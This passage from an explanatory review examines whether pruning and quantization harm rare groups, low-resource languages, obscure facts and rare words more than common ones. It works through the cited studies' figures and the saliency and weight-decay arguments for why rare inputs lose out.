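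Group size explains only some of these results. Men are the smaller group in CelebA, but the unpruned hair-colour networks made a third as many errors on them as on women, and 95% pruning lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for men compared with 1.8 for women. Hardly any of the men are blond, so a network that labels a man "not blond" is usually right. About 20% of the women are blond, and many others presumably have light brown hair that could be mistaken for blond.

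Women in CelebA are thus a large group with many photographs near the decision boundary, where the network's answer would switch. In Tran and colleagues' theory, closeness to this boundary is a separate cause of uneven damage, alongside a measure that tends to be larger for smaller groups. Closeness could also explain why results for the two sexes diverged when the groups were equal in size.

The effects of rarity and difficulty are hard to separate for the smallest groups, as they are for the rare diseases in chest X-rays. The intact networks already missed most blond men and recognized "Others" in UTKFace poorly.

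For language models, there is even less reason to assume that rarity is the cause. None of these bias studies counts how often each group appears in the training text, and men, whose scores changed considerably in two of them, are certainly not rare there. A model's uncertainty about an individual answer better predicts whether that answer will change, but not whether the change will be for better or worse. Similarly, Iofinova and colleagues found that the photograph labels that changed after pruning were mostly ones the intact network had assigned with low confidence. The direction of the bias was more predictable for photographs. At the highest sparsities, a trait's bias amplification in the intact network accounted for about 73% of the variation between traits.

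## Do multilingual models lose the less-used languages?

Languages are a better test of the effect of rarity than groups of people, because researchers know roughly how much training text each language has, and the amounts differ enormously. Pruning seems to do the most damage to languages with little training text. Quantization does less damage overall and its effects vary more between models, though small models stored at 3 or 4 bits often lose more performance in other languages than in English.

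### A translator for 100 languages

In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) compressed M2M-100, a translation model with 12 billion weights. They sorted its languages into categories by how many sentence pairs each had with English. Seven languages had over 100 million pairs and 16 had at most 100,000. They put each translation direction, such as Danish to Xhosa, in the category of the language with less data.

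They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and kept the 3,763 translation directions in which the uncompressed model scored above 12. Removing the smallest 30% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, lowered the average score by 6.6%, from 22.44 to 20.95, and removing 45% lowered it by 32.6%. Storing weights and activations as 8-bit integers lowered it by only 0.6%.

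At 30% sparsity, the categories with less data had larger relative losses. Quantization caused much smaller losses in every category, although a few translation directions still declined sharply. The target language mattered more than the source language, probably because writing in a language requires more knowledge of it than getting the gist does. The directions that both methods damaged most were translations into Cebuano, Igbo, Xhosa and Zulu, which all use the Latin alphabet.

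Mohammadshahi and colleagues also looked for individual sentences whose translation score changed by more than half the scale. Out of millions of translations, pruning 30% of the weights lowered the score by this much for 1,521 and raised it for 863. Quantization lowered it for 268 and raised it for 308. Of the translations that pruning made this much worse, 13.7% were in the wrong language, compared with 5.9% before pruning. Others were fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, an Asturian sentence about traffic flow was translated as one about the earliest inhabitants of a place.

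Most of the sentences that improved sharply after pruning involved languages with a medium amount of data. The unpruned model translated an Afrikaans sentence about railway tracks as a list of vegetables, while the pruned model translated it correctly. Mohammadshahi and colleagues suggest that pruning removed errors memorized from badly matched training sentences, much as it kept image classifiers from learning wrong labels. But only very bad translations can improve by half the scale, so almost any change to the model might fix a few of them.

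Pruning also did some harm in languages with plenty of data. In French, one measure of gender bias rose from 13.9% to 29.0% after 30% pruning, although translation quality hardly changed. The measure is the difference between the model's scores on male and female characters, divided by the sum of those scores.

The study can't show what happens to the languages M2M-100 already translated badly, because the cutoff at 12 excluded most of them. Only ten of the tested directions are between two languages from the category with the least data.

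### What human raters noticed

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), Marchisio, Dash and colleagues tested four language models with 8 to 103 billion weights. When they stored the largest at 4 bits with GPTQ, its average score on automatic tests fell by 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French. Human ratings fell by 16.0% in Japanese and 16.6% in French.

These percentages are not directly comparable. The raters saw one answer from each version of the model and chose the better one, so two equally good versions would each win 50% of the time. A fall of 16.0% from there means that the compressed model won 42% of the time. With 150 prompts per language, the standard error is about 4 points, so 42% is about two standard errors below 50%, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. On an easier set of prompts, raters slightly preferred the 4-bit model's Japanese answers.

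The evidence is stronger for all five languages together. On the harder prompts, the compressed model lost to the intact one in every language, with an average win rate of about 45%. That is unlikely to be chance if the 750 comparisons are independent, but they may not be, because the prompts were translations of the same 150. Automatic tests probably miss some of the damage, but the results don't show that they miss more in Japanese than in English.

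### Alphabet or amount of text?

On automatic tests, Marchisio and colleagues found larger losses in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. With the simplest 4-bit method, the 103-billion-weight model's scores fell by 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and by 0.7% in five European languages. Human raters saw no such gap, and with GPTQ their ratings fell by 10.3% for Japanese and Korean and 10.6% for French and Spanish.

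The languages with other scripts also tend to have less text. The developer hasn't published the model's training data, so Marchisio and colleagues instead used the size of each language in mC4, a public collection of web text. Those sizes range from 26 gigabytes for Korean to 433 for Spanish. Text size accounted for 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% with the simplest 4-bit method. Script alone accounts for about 52%, calculated from the same 4-bit figures. Nine languages are too few to separate the two explanations. Italian and Japanese have almost equal amounts of text, and they lost 1.2% and 1.4%.

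Script had little effect in a test on more languages. Marchisio and colleagues quantized Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, to 4 bits and tested its reading comprehension. Accuracy fell by 4.2% in English, by an average of 8.1% in 12 other languages that use the Latin alphabet and 9.1% in nine languages with other scripts. In Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, it fell by 13.8%.

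Low-resource languages that use the Latin alphabet make it easier to separate the explanations. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) included seven such African languages when quantizing an 8-billion-weight Llama model to 4 bits. The table gives the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text, calculated from the paper's results.

| Language | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English calibration data | GPTQ, calibration data in ten languages |
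|---|---|---|---|
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Xhosa | 22% | 29% | 12% |
| Yoruba | 24% | 28% | 12% |
| Zulu | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| Sesotho | 32% | 62% | 18% |
| Igbo | 33% | 66% | 27% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

With plain rounding, all seven African languages lost more than Chinese did, so the amount of text predicts these losses better than the alphabet does. These results should be treated with some caution, because a third method, AWQ, appeared to improve the model in six of the seven African languages, lowering perplexity in Zulu by 24%. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the AWQ figures may come from a different set-up.

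Among languages with plenty of text, however, closeness to English can matter a lot. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) used GPTQ to store a 3-billion-weight Qwen model at 3 bits. Perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value in English, 1.6 times in Spanish and French, 2.4 times in Chinese, 3.0 times in Japanese and 4.4 times in Arabic. Chinese is one of the main languages in Qwen's training, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain its loss.

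Thomas used only English calibration data, which may explain much of the result. Chimoto and colleagues found that switching GPTQ from English to ten-language calibration data cut the rise in perplexity from 29% to 13% for Chinese and from 73% to 30% for Hausa. Hausa and Igbo still lost more than twice as much as English. The language of the calibration data seems to matter less in large models. In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) found no significant difference between English, Norwegian and Malayalam calibration text for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, though they tested it only in English and Norwegian.

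### Knowledge scores and multilingual scores

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. They conclude that compressed models largely keep their factual knowledge but lose more of their multilingual ability. An 8-billion-weight Llama model pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda kept 84% of its knowledge score and 68% of its multilingual score. With 4-bit GPTQ, it kept 99.9% and 90%. The pattern was weaker in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, which kept slightly more of its multilingual score than of its knowledge score after the same pruning.

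These two scores are a poor basis for comparing languages. Half of the multilingual score comes from BBQ, the social-bias test, and the knowledge score includes several tests of common sense. The pruned Llama model kept 73% of its accuracy on the other half of the multilingual score, a multilingual version of MMLU, but only 66% on MMLU itself, an English exam with similar questions.

The results for individual languages are more informative. Von Rad and colleagues compared ten high-resource languages with five low-resource ones (Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba) and found no consistent extra loss in the low-resource group. But the questions have four options, and the intact Llama model scored only 47% in that group, compared with 60% in the other. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 22 points and 35 points, so an equal drop in points is a larger proportional loss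 for the low-resource group.

| Model and method | Accuracy kept, high-resource | Accuracy kept, low-resource | Kept above chance, high-resource | Kept above chance, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, 50% | 75% | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| Llama, SparseGPT, 50% | 83% | 79% | 71% | 55% |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 | 54% | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama, GPTQ, 4-bit | 87% | 92% | 77% | 83% |
| Llama, AWQ, 4-bit | 96% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
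| Qwen, Wanda, 50% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, 50% | 91% | 88% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen, GPTQ, 4-bit | 98% | 97% | 96% | 94% |

After this correction, pruning hurt the low-resource languages more in every row, and the gap was wide for the Llama model at 50% sparsity. After pruning with Wanda, that model scored 22.75% in Yoruba, no better than guessing. Quantization showed no consistent gap, and its differences were small enough to be due to chance. Pruning also damaged M2M-100 far more unevenly than quantization did.

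### Tokens and starting accuracy

Tokenization might explain why compression harms some languages more than others. Models usually split text in less-used languages, and in many non-Latin scripts, into more and shorter tokens. Suppose compression makes each correct token 20% less probable. A one-token word then becomes 20% less probable, but a three-token word becomes 49% less probable. Perplexity is an average per token, so it would understate the damage to the three-token word.

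Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, suggests this explanation for a large loss in Russian. Soualhi stored small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models at 4 bits, without calibration data, and gave them ten-option exam questions in eight languages. The 2-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy in Russian fell from 23.6% to 7.5%. But the 4-billion-weight version's rose from 61.2% to 62.8%, even though models in the same family normally split text in the same way. The smaller model's 7.5% is also below the 10% expected from guessing. Soualhi found that models with such low scores often failed to produce a valid answer, so the score doesn't show how much Russian the model had lost.

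Equal damage can also look unequal when some languages start with lower accuracy. In Thomas's 3-bit Qwen model, accuracy on four-option exam questions fell by nearly the same amount in English (22.9 points), Japanese (21.4) and Korean (21.9). But English started at 64.7% and kept 42% of its accuracy above chance, while Japanese started at 52.1% and kept 21%. Korean started at 50.0% and kept 12%, which left the model little better than guessing in that language.

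Comparing languages that start at about the same accuracy avoids this problem, and Soualhi's results allow two such comparisons. In the smaller Gemma model, Arabic and Swahili started at 36.9% and 35.9%. Arabic lost 0.7 points and Swahili lost 5.5, as expected if languages with less text lose more accuracy. In the larger Gemma model, they started at 48.6% and 49.2%, but Arabic lost 11.4 points and Swahili 7.1. Starting accuracy can't explain either difference, and the amount of text explains only the smaller model's.

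## Do compressed language models lose rare facts and words first?

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) introduced a set of tests called LLM-KICK in *Compressing LLMs*. They found that pruned chatbots lost accuracy on trivia questions once 30–35% of their weights had been removed, although perplexity hardly changed until many more had been removed. They didn't separate famous facts from obscure ones, and researchers who did so in 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

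Wu and colleagues found that compressed models keep a larger share of their accuracy on obscure people and places than on famous ones. In contrast, Wang and Bagci found that compressed models lose facts with rare answers first, and Singh and colleagues found that small models forget what rare words mean. These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because a model can often guess the right answer about someone it knows nothing about. But guessing explains only part of the evidence, and Wang and Bagci, who proposed a version of this explanation, didn't test it on the questions that produced the conflict.

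### Questions about obscure people and places

Wu and colleagues compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion weights (a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma), using 11 methods at several strengths. Their main test was PopQA, about 14,000 questions that each ask for one fact about a person, place or work. They ranked the questions by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets and split them into three equal groups. The models had to answer from memory, and a response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

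The intact Llama model got 26% of the questions right. Its accuracy was about 30 points higher on the most famous third of subjects than on the rest, which implies roughly 46% for the famous subjects and 16% for the rest.

After compression, the obscure group nearly always had higher retention. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Head-to-Tail, a set of 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics, and found a weaker pattern. The table shows how often each result occurred among 105 compressed versions of the three models.

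| Result | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Retention higher for obscure subjects than for famous ones | 104 | 82 |
| Retention for obscure subjects above the overall figure | 104 | 93 |
| Retention for famous subjects below the overall figure | 92 | 49 |
| Larger share of known answers lost for famous subjects than for obscure ones | 93 | 48 |

The gap on PopQA depended on the compression method. With three of the four quantization methods at 4 bits, every group's retention was within 5.3 points of the overall figure. When Wu and colleagues pruned half the weights without a fixed pattern, retention for obscure subjects was 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall figure. With patterned pruning, which removes two of every four weights or four of every eight, it was 22.7 to 39.5 points above. For example, a model that kept 35% of its accuracy overall after patterned pruning would have kept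 about 58–75% on obscure subjects.

These are relative figures. In most versions that still worked, the models remained more accurate on famous subjects.

Users would get little warning of these losses. With 4-bit GPTQ, the Llama model wrongly answered 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously got right. Wu and colleagues estimated its confidence in these new wrong answers from the probabilities it gave them, adjusted to match how often such answers are right. Its median confidence was 0.50 for obscure subjects and 0.60 for famous ones, about what it would be if half or more of these answers were right.

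### Facts with rare answers

Wang and Bagci measured how common the answer is, rather than how famous the subject is. They tested eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and damaged each in up to seven ways. Four were random, and consisted of adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They increased each kind of damage in steps until the model had lost most of its ability.

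Two of their tasks test factual recall. In one, the model names the capitals of 78 countries. In the other, SciQ, it answers science questions without seeing any answer options. To estimate how common each fact is, they searched Dolma, a public collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. For capitals, they counted how often the country and its capital occur together, and for SciQ, how often the answer occurs.

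They then calculated the survival of each fact the intact model knew, meaning the share of damaged versions that still got it right. Common facts survived more often in all eight models. The median rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ. The search tool had wrongly returned counts of zero for Bulgaria with Sofia and Italy with Rome, and correcting these raised the median for capitals to 0.48.

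Wang and Bagci preregistered these tests. They wrote down the prediction and the pass mark after the models had answered but before anyone had counted the frequencies.

Damaged models might favour common words whether or not they remember the fact. To check this, Wang and Bagci used a control task that requires no memory of facts. The prompt lists twelve keys, each with a three-digit code, and the model must give the code for one of them. Some codes are much more common in ordinary text than others, so a preference for common answers would make those codes survive longer. The median correlation between how common a code was and how long it survived was only 0.08, although it reached 0.16–0.28 in three models.

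This control can't fully rule out such a preference, because a model that can read the answer in its prompt has little need to guess. A model that has forgotten a capital may well name a famous city. But only 2–11% of the wrong answers named another capital from the list, so the damaged models can't have guessed famous capitals very often.

### The capital or the country?

Famous countries tend to have famous capitals, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two matters. Wang and Bagci separated them with partial correlations, which estimate how strongly two quantities are related when a third is held constant. Let s be a fact's survival, a the frequency of the capital and c the frequency of the country. Then:

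partial correlation of s and a = (r_sa − r_sc × r_ac) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_ac²))

Each r is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. Suppose survival correlates at 0.6 with the capital's frequency and at 0.4 with the country's, and the two frequencies correlate at 0.65 with each other. The partial correlation is then 0.49 for the capital and 0.02 for the country. In this example, the country's frequency seems to matter only because famous countries tend to have famous capitals.

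The real results were similar. The capital's frequency had a partial correlation of 0.48 to 0.70 with survival, depending on the model, when the country's frequency was held constant. The country's frequency had a partial correlation of −0.22 to 0.18 when the capital's was held constant. Each calculation includes at most 78 countries, so the country's frequency could still have a small effect.

### How far these results go

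Rarity has a moderate effect. The share of ability that survived damage differed by 17 percentage points between the rarest and most common quarters of answers, and by 42 points between the most fragile and most robust answer formats. The effect of rarity was weakest with GPTQ (0.23, against 0.36 for Wanda and 0.37 for SparseGPT). GPTQ is a form of quantization, the kind of compression most people use at home.

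Several of Wang and Bagci's other predictions failed. They expected tasks to fail in much the same order in every model. This held for Wanda and SparseGPT, with median correlations between models of about 0.92, but the median for GPTQ was only 0.10. Tasks with long answers, such as writing code, kept their place in the order in only 10 of 16 cases, short of the required 75%. Predictions of how much accuracy each task would keep were off by 11–12 points, above the limit of 10. They also predicted that choosing from a list would be more robust than writing an answer in at least seven of the eight models, but under one way of scoring, this was true in only five.

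These failures are evidence against the broader idea that every kind of compression causes forgetting in the same order, though none of them directly concerns rare facts.

The results also help explain why some researchers report that factual knowledge fails early and others that it holds up well. The outcome depends heavily on which facts a study tests. Recalling the capitals of well-known countries was among the most robust of the 16 tasks in every model, while answering exam questions on subjects such as history and nutrition was more fragile than average.

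### Words that small models can no longer define

Singh and colleagues tested 27 downloadable models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, in quantized versions down to the 2.6-bit Q2_K setting. For each of 429 rare English words, such as "recondite", they asked the model to define the word in one sentence and to write three sentences on a given topic that included the word.

At Q2_K, three of the models stopped producing usable text. The models with fewer than 2 billion weights that still worked gave 20–67% fewer correct definitions. Most models with 3 billion weights or more gave at most 14% fewer, though one with 3.8 billion gave 43% fewer.

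The loss can be hard to notice. Quantizing a Granite model with 1 billion weights reduced its correct definitions from 84% to 48%, but 89% of its three-sentence responses still included the requested word, down from 91%. The original model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, while the quantized one described the word as unrecognized, possibly a misspelling of "dire". When asked to use it, the quantized model wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

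Asking a model to use the word is a very easy test, because the prompt contains the word and any response that includes it counts as correct. The gap between the two tests therefore shows that fluent text doesn't guarantee understanding, but not that compression harms rare words more than common ones. To test that, Singh and colleagues also ran the definition test on 100 common words. The table shows the change in correct definitions at Q2_K, and the share of known rare words lost in the least rare and rarest thirds of the list.

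| Model | Common words | Rare words | Known words lost, least rare third | Known words lost, rarest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2, 0.7 billion weights | +4% | −42% | 34% | 58% |
| Granite, 1 billion | −12% | −44% | 37% | 57% |
| LFM2, 1.2 billion | −13% | −30% | 21% | 51% |
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion | −8% | −49% | 48% | 67% |
| Llama, 1.2 billion | −30% | −61% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | −37% | −67% | 53% | 80% |

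The comparison with common words is the stronger evidence. Both columns come from the same definition task, so the larger loss on rare words can't be explained simply by definitions being harder. Of the eight models with under 2 billion weights, six lost significantly more on rare words than on common ones, and none showed the opposite.

The last two columns include only words that the intact model defined correctly. This may exaggerate the trend, because lucky answers are probably more common among the rarest words. When Singh and colleagues included all 429 words, the trend was significant in only two of seven models. But that analysis has a weakness too, because it includes words that the models didn't know before compression and so couldn't lose.

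The scoring seems sound. It uses a list of accepted synonyms, and two language models judged all 98,409 definitions without being told which version had written each one. The losses calculated from their judgments differed from the published losses by about 2.5 points on average.

Among the models that still worked, the number of weights predicted how well definitions survived (a rank correlation of 0.72) much better than the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary did (0.12). The weak correlation with vocabulary size counts against the idea that models lose rare words because the tokenizer splits them into several tokens. Two models that store 7 to 8 billion weights but use only 1 to 1.5 billion for each token were as robust as other large models, so the number of stored weights may matter more than the number in use. Losses also differed between providers' versions of the same model. One provider's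 Q2_K version of Llama 3.2 1B lost 61% of its definitions, and another's lost 44%.

### One model, two opposite results

Singh and colleagues argue that their results don't conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who tested larger models and measured the fame of a subject, not the frequency of a word. But model size doesn't explain much of the difference, because the PopQA study and Wang and Bagci's study both compressed Gemma 2 9B with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. In the test on capitals, rare facts failed first, with a correlation of 0.50. On PopQA, retention was higher for obscure subjects than for famous ones in all 35 compressed versions of the model. The difference must therefore come mainly from the questions and how the researchers scored them.

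Larger models seem to forget in a similar order, but only under heavier damage. Wang and Bagci kept increasing the damage until even the model with 32 billion weights failed, while Singh and colleagues stopped at Q2_K, which hardly affects most large models.

Wang and Bagci offer two reasons for the conflict. First, PopQA's groups reflect how famous the subject is, and fame had no clear effect of its own in the test on capitals. Second, retention counts every right answer, including answers to questions that the intact model got wrong or got right only by guessing. They suggest that damaged models tend to give common default answers, which would be right for some obscure subjects. But they didn't test this on Wu and colleagues' data.

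### Counting only known facts

The second reason can be partly tested, because Wu and colleagues also report the share of previously correct answers that each model lost. If the obscure group's advantage came only from questions the intact model got wrong, it should disappear in this measure.

On Head-to-Tail, retention was higher for obscure subjects than for better-known ones in 82 of the 105 compressed versions. But the share of previously correct answers that became wrong was smaller for obscure subjects in only 48 versions. In at least 34 versions, then, the higher retention must have come from questions that the model got wrong before compression and right afterwards.

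On PopQA, models still lost a larger share of their known answers about famous subjects than about obscure ones in 93 versions. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of the Llama model's layers, it lost 19% of its known answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about the other two groups. Comparing only answers that were right before compression therefore does not resolve the conflict.

The restriction may fail on PopQA because one right answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Random guesses often change after compression, which makes obscure facts look fragile. But a default answer that the model gives to every question of a certain type is likely to survive, which makes obscure facts look robust. The test on capitals is less affected because it required every answer about a country to be right.

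### Could guessing explain the PopQA result?

Many PopQA questions ask for a person's occupation, the sport they play or the country a place is in. A model can often guess the answer, because a few answers cover a large share of these questions. A model that has never read about a person may still infer a likely country from the name. The scoring could also favor common answers, since a rambling response is more likely to contain a short, common word such as "actor" than the name of someone's mother.

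The size of the effect gives an idea of how many guesses it would take. Suppose that, with 5% of the layers removed, the Llama model lost 39% of its real knowledge in every group, and that all its correct guesses survived. If g is the share of right answers about obscure subjects that were guesses, then:

(1 − g) × 39% = 19%, so g ≈ 51%

About half of the right answers in the obscure group would have to be guesses, which is 8 per 100 questions. If the model really lost 50% of what it knew about obscure subjects, guesses would have to make up 62% of the right answers. That is a lot, but it seems possible for questions with so few likely answers.

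The subjects in the middle group are more famous than those in the obscure group, but the intact model was about equally accurate on both. This would make sense if the questions about obscure subjects were easier to guess, for instance because they had common answers more often. Wu and colleagues report results by popularity but not by type of question, so it's unclear whether they did.

### Occupations, parents and universities

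*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check because it reports accuracy separately for 26 types of question. The researchers tested two Qwen models and a Llama with 7 to 14 billion weights, mostly at 4 and 8 bits. The losses were usually small. For example, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to between 60.1% and 60.7% at 4 bits. But accuracy fell from 73.1% to 25.2% in a 4-bit GPTQ version of the 14-billion-weight model. That copy was probably faulty, since other 4-bit versions scored about 70%.

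The table shows retention for some of the question types, calculated from their results. The middle column is the average for five ordinary 4-bit versions of the Qwen models.

| The question asks for | Ordinary 4-bit versions | Badly damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| A person's mother | 85% | 2% |
| A person's father | 89% | 11% |
| A company's chief executive | 91% | 3% |
| A sports player's position | 94% | 7% |
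| A person's occupation | 96% | 26% |
| The instrument a person plays | 97% | 78% |
| A person's university | 98% | 90% |
| The sport a person plays | 98% | 58% |
| The continent a landmark is on | 98% | 56% |

Most of this fits the guessing explanation. In the ordinary versions, accuracy fell most on questions about parents and chief executives, which require a particular name. It fell less on questions about occupations, instruments, sports and continents, which have fewer likely answers. Low starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because both intact models were less accurate on occupations than on mothers.

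Two rows don't fit as well. The damaged model lost nearly all its accuracy on sports positions, even though any sport has only a few. Its accuracy on universities barely fell, even though there are many of them, but that row might fit if a few famous universities account for most of the answers. The differences in the middle column are also only a few points. Wang and colleagues didn't group the people by fame, so the table can show that some types of question are more robust, but not whether a person's obscurity makes a difference.

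### Rare words with common definitions

The definition test counts against the idea that only the answer's frequency matters. "Dirge" is a rare word, but its definition, "a mournful song", uses common words. If the idea were right, small models should keep definitions like this, but they lost many of them.

The test on capitals may have missed an effect of this kind because every country is fairly well known. The median word on Singh and colleagues' list occurs about 0.2 times per million words of English, by their figures. That would still be several hundred thousand occurrences in a collection as large as Dolma, but the names of most countries are far more common. Fame might matter only for subjects mentioned much less often than any country.

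A better explanation may be how easily the model can guess the answer without knowing the fact. "Politician" is a good guess for many people's occupations, but the model has no similar default for the definition of "dirge". This would explain why facts about obscure subjects appear robust on PopQA, while definitions of rare words don't. It would also fit the weaker result on Head-to-Tail if questions about films, books and academic work more often require a particular name.

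Researchers could test this by replacing each name in PopQA with an invented one. If the intact model still gives the same answer, it was probably guessing, and the question should not count as known. They could also compare obscure and famous subjects whose answers are equally common. If the advantage of obscure subjects disappears in both tests, guessing is the cause. If it remains, obscure facts do survive compression better in some cases, and nobody has a good explanation for that yet.

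### What frequency leaves unexplained

*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds weaker evidence that specialized knowledge is easily lost in compression. Ning and colleagues compressed six models with 7 to 70 billion weights and tested them on two Chinese-language tests. The compressed models usually retained more of their performance on C-Eval, which covers school and university subjects, than on RoleEval, which asks about people and characters. The gap was modest with quantization and wider with pruning. Ning and colleagues treat RoleEval as a test of long-tail knowledge, but the two tests also differ in subject and probably in difficulty, so the gap may have little to do with how often each fact appears in the training text.

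It's also uncertain how much rarity matters at the compression levels most people use. Wang and Bagci averaged survival over damage ranging from mild to nearly total, so their correlations don't show which facts disappear first in an ordinary 4-bit model. In Singh and colleagues' main tests, standard 4-bit compression caused no significant loss of rare-word definitions in any model with at least 1 billion weights, but two of the three smaller models lost 8–12%.

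Even under heavy damage, frequency is a poor guide to which facts a model will lose. A correlation of 0.42 means that frequency accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how facts rank by survival. A fact's survival under random damage predicted its survival under compression much better, with median correlations of 0.69 for Wanda, 0.71 for SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ. These correlations were still between 0.51 and 0.63 when Wang and Bagci controlled for both the answer's frequency and its margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the best wrong one. Some facts are therefore fragile for reasons other than frequency and margin, and they tend to be the same facts whether the damage comes from noise, pruning or quantization.

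## Why would compression hurt rare examples most?

Most pruning methods delete the weights that matter least to a network's average performance. Rare inputs have little effect on that average, so the weights that only they need seem unimportant. This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't apply to plain rounding, which doesn't choose among weights, and it can't easily explain why random damage also removes rare facts first. Researchers have proposed other causes, including narrow margins, conflicts between groups that share the same weights, and the loss of memorized examples.

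### What a weight is worth on average

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), derived a formula for how much the training loss would rise if they deleted a weight. This spared them from deleting every weight in turn to find out. For a small change δ in one weight:

rise in loss ≈ g·δ + ½·h·δ²

Here g is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. At the end of training the loss is at a minimum, so g is zero. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, which gives the weight's saliency, the estimated cost of deleting it:

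saliency = ½·h·w²

Le Cun and colleagues predicted how much deleting many weights would raise the loss by adding up the weights' saliencies. In a network with about 2,600 adjustable weights that read handwritten postcodes, the prediction was accurate for up to about 800 deletions. Beyond that, interactions between weights, which the formula omits, became important. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first.

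The curvature h is an average over the training set, and this is where frequency comes in. Suppose that a group makes up a fraction p of the inputs, that only this group uses a certain weight, and that the curvature of the group's own loss is k. The average curvature is then p·k, so:

cost to the group = ½·k·w²

cost to the average = p · ½·k·w²

Suppose 10% of inputs need one weight and 0.1% need another, and deleting either weight would raise the loss on the inputs that need it by 2. A rise of that size typically means that the probability of the right answer falls to about a seventh of what it was. Deleting the common group's weight would raise the average loss by 0.2, while deleting the rare group's would raise it by 0.002, so the common group's weight scores 100 times higher. With any cut-off between those two figures, pruning deletes the rare group's weight and keeps the common group's,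 even though either deletion would raise the affected group's loss by the same amount.

In Sun and colleagues' Wanda method, how often an input is active affects a weight's score through the input's norm. If two inputs reach the same value whenever they are active, but one is active on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.1%, their norms differ by a factor of 10 (√100), and two equal weights score 10 to 1. Their saliencies would differ by 100 to 1, but saliency contains the square of the weight, so under both rules the rarer input's weight has to be 10 times as large to score the same. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the weights that Wanda favours as "both large and frequently used".

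If very few tokens activate an input, the calibration data may contain none of them, and the input's weights then get a Wanda score of zero. If one token in a million activates an input, and such tokens are scattered at random, about 77% of samples of 262,000 tokens will contain none.

The same formula helps explain why pruning can hurt a network's performance more on corrupted photographs than on clean ones, as Hooker and colleagues found with speckled noise. A weight's saliency applies only to the kind of data used to calculate it, so a weight that matters little for clean photographs may matter a lot for noisy ones. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) extends the formula to noisy data to show why pruning can be especially harmful on such data.

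This argument assumes that only one group uses the weight. A weight that helps detect fur helps the network recognize both deer and lynx, and the deer photographs alone are enough to give it a high score. Rare inputs should lose more only where they depend on weights that common inputs don't need. It's unclear how often that happens, especially if networks store rare and common features in the same weights, as the theory of superposition implies.

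### Small weights and spare copies

Magnitude pruning uses no data, so it can't discount rare inputs directly. But training may already have made their weights smaller. Many training programs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppose that a group, again a fraction p of the inputs, would be served best by a weight of exactly 1. Training then minimizes:

p·(1 − w)²/2 + λ·w²/2

The first term is the group's contribution to the average loss, and the second is the penalty, with strength λ. At the minimum the slope is zero, so −p·(1 − w) + λ·w = 0, which gives:

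w = p / (p + λ)

With λ = 0.001, the weight is 0.99 for a group that makes up 10% of the inputs and 0.5 for one that makes up 0.1%, so magnitude pruning deletes the rare group's weight first. The effect is strong only for groups whose share is close to λ or below it. A group with 1% of the inputs still gets a weight of 0.91. The effect also widens the gap between the first two groups under Wanda, where the common group's weight would now score about 20 times as high as the rare group's.

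In this example, deleting the smaller weight quadruples the rare group's own loss, from 0.125 to 0.5. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which refined Optimal Brain Damage, warns that magnitude-based methods often delete the wrong weights because small ones can be necessary for low error.

Khalid and colleagues suggest another reason for their chest X-ray results. A network sees common diseases more often during training, so it develops richer and more redundant features for them than for rare diseases. Suppose that ten neurons can each detect a common disease and only one can detect a rare disease. Deleting half of the network's neurons at random would remove the rare disease's only detector half the time, but would remove all ten detectors for the common disease less than once in 1,000 times. Redundancy would therefore protect common diseases even if pruning ignored the data.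 The idea is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of losses and don't measure redundancy directly.

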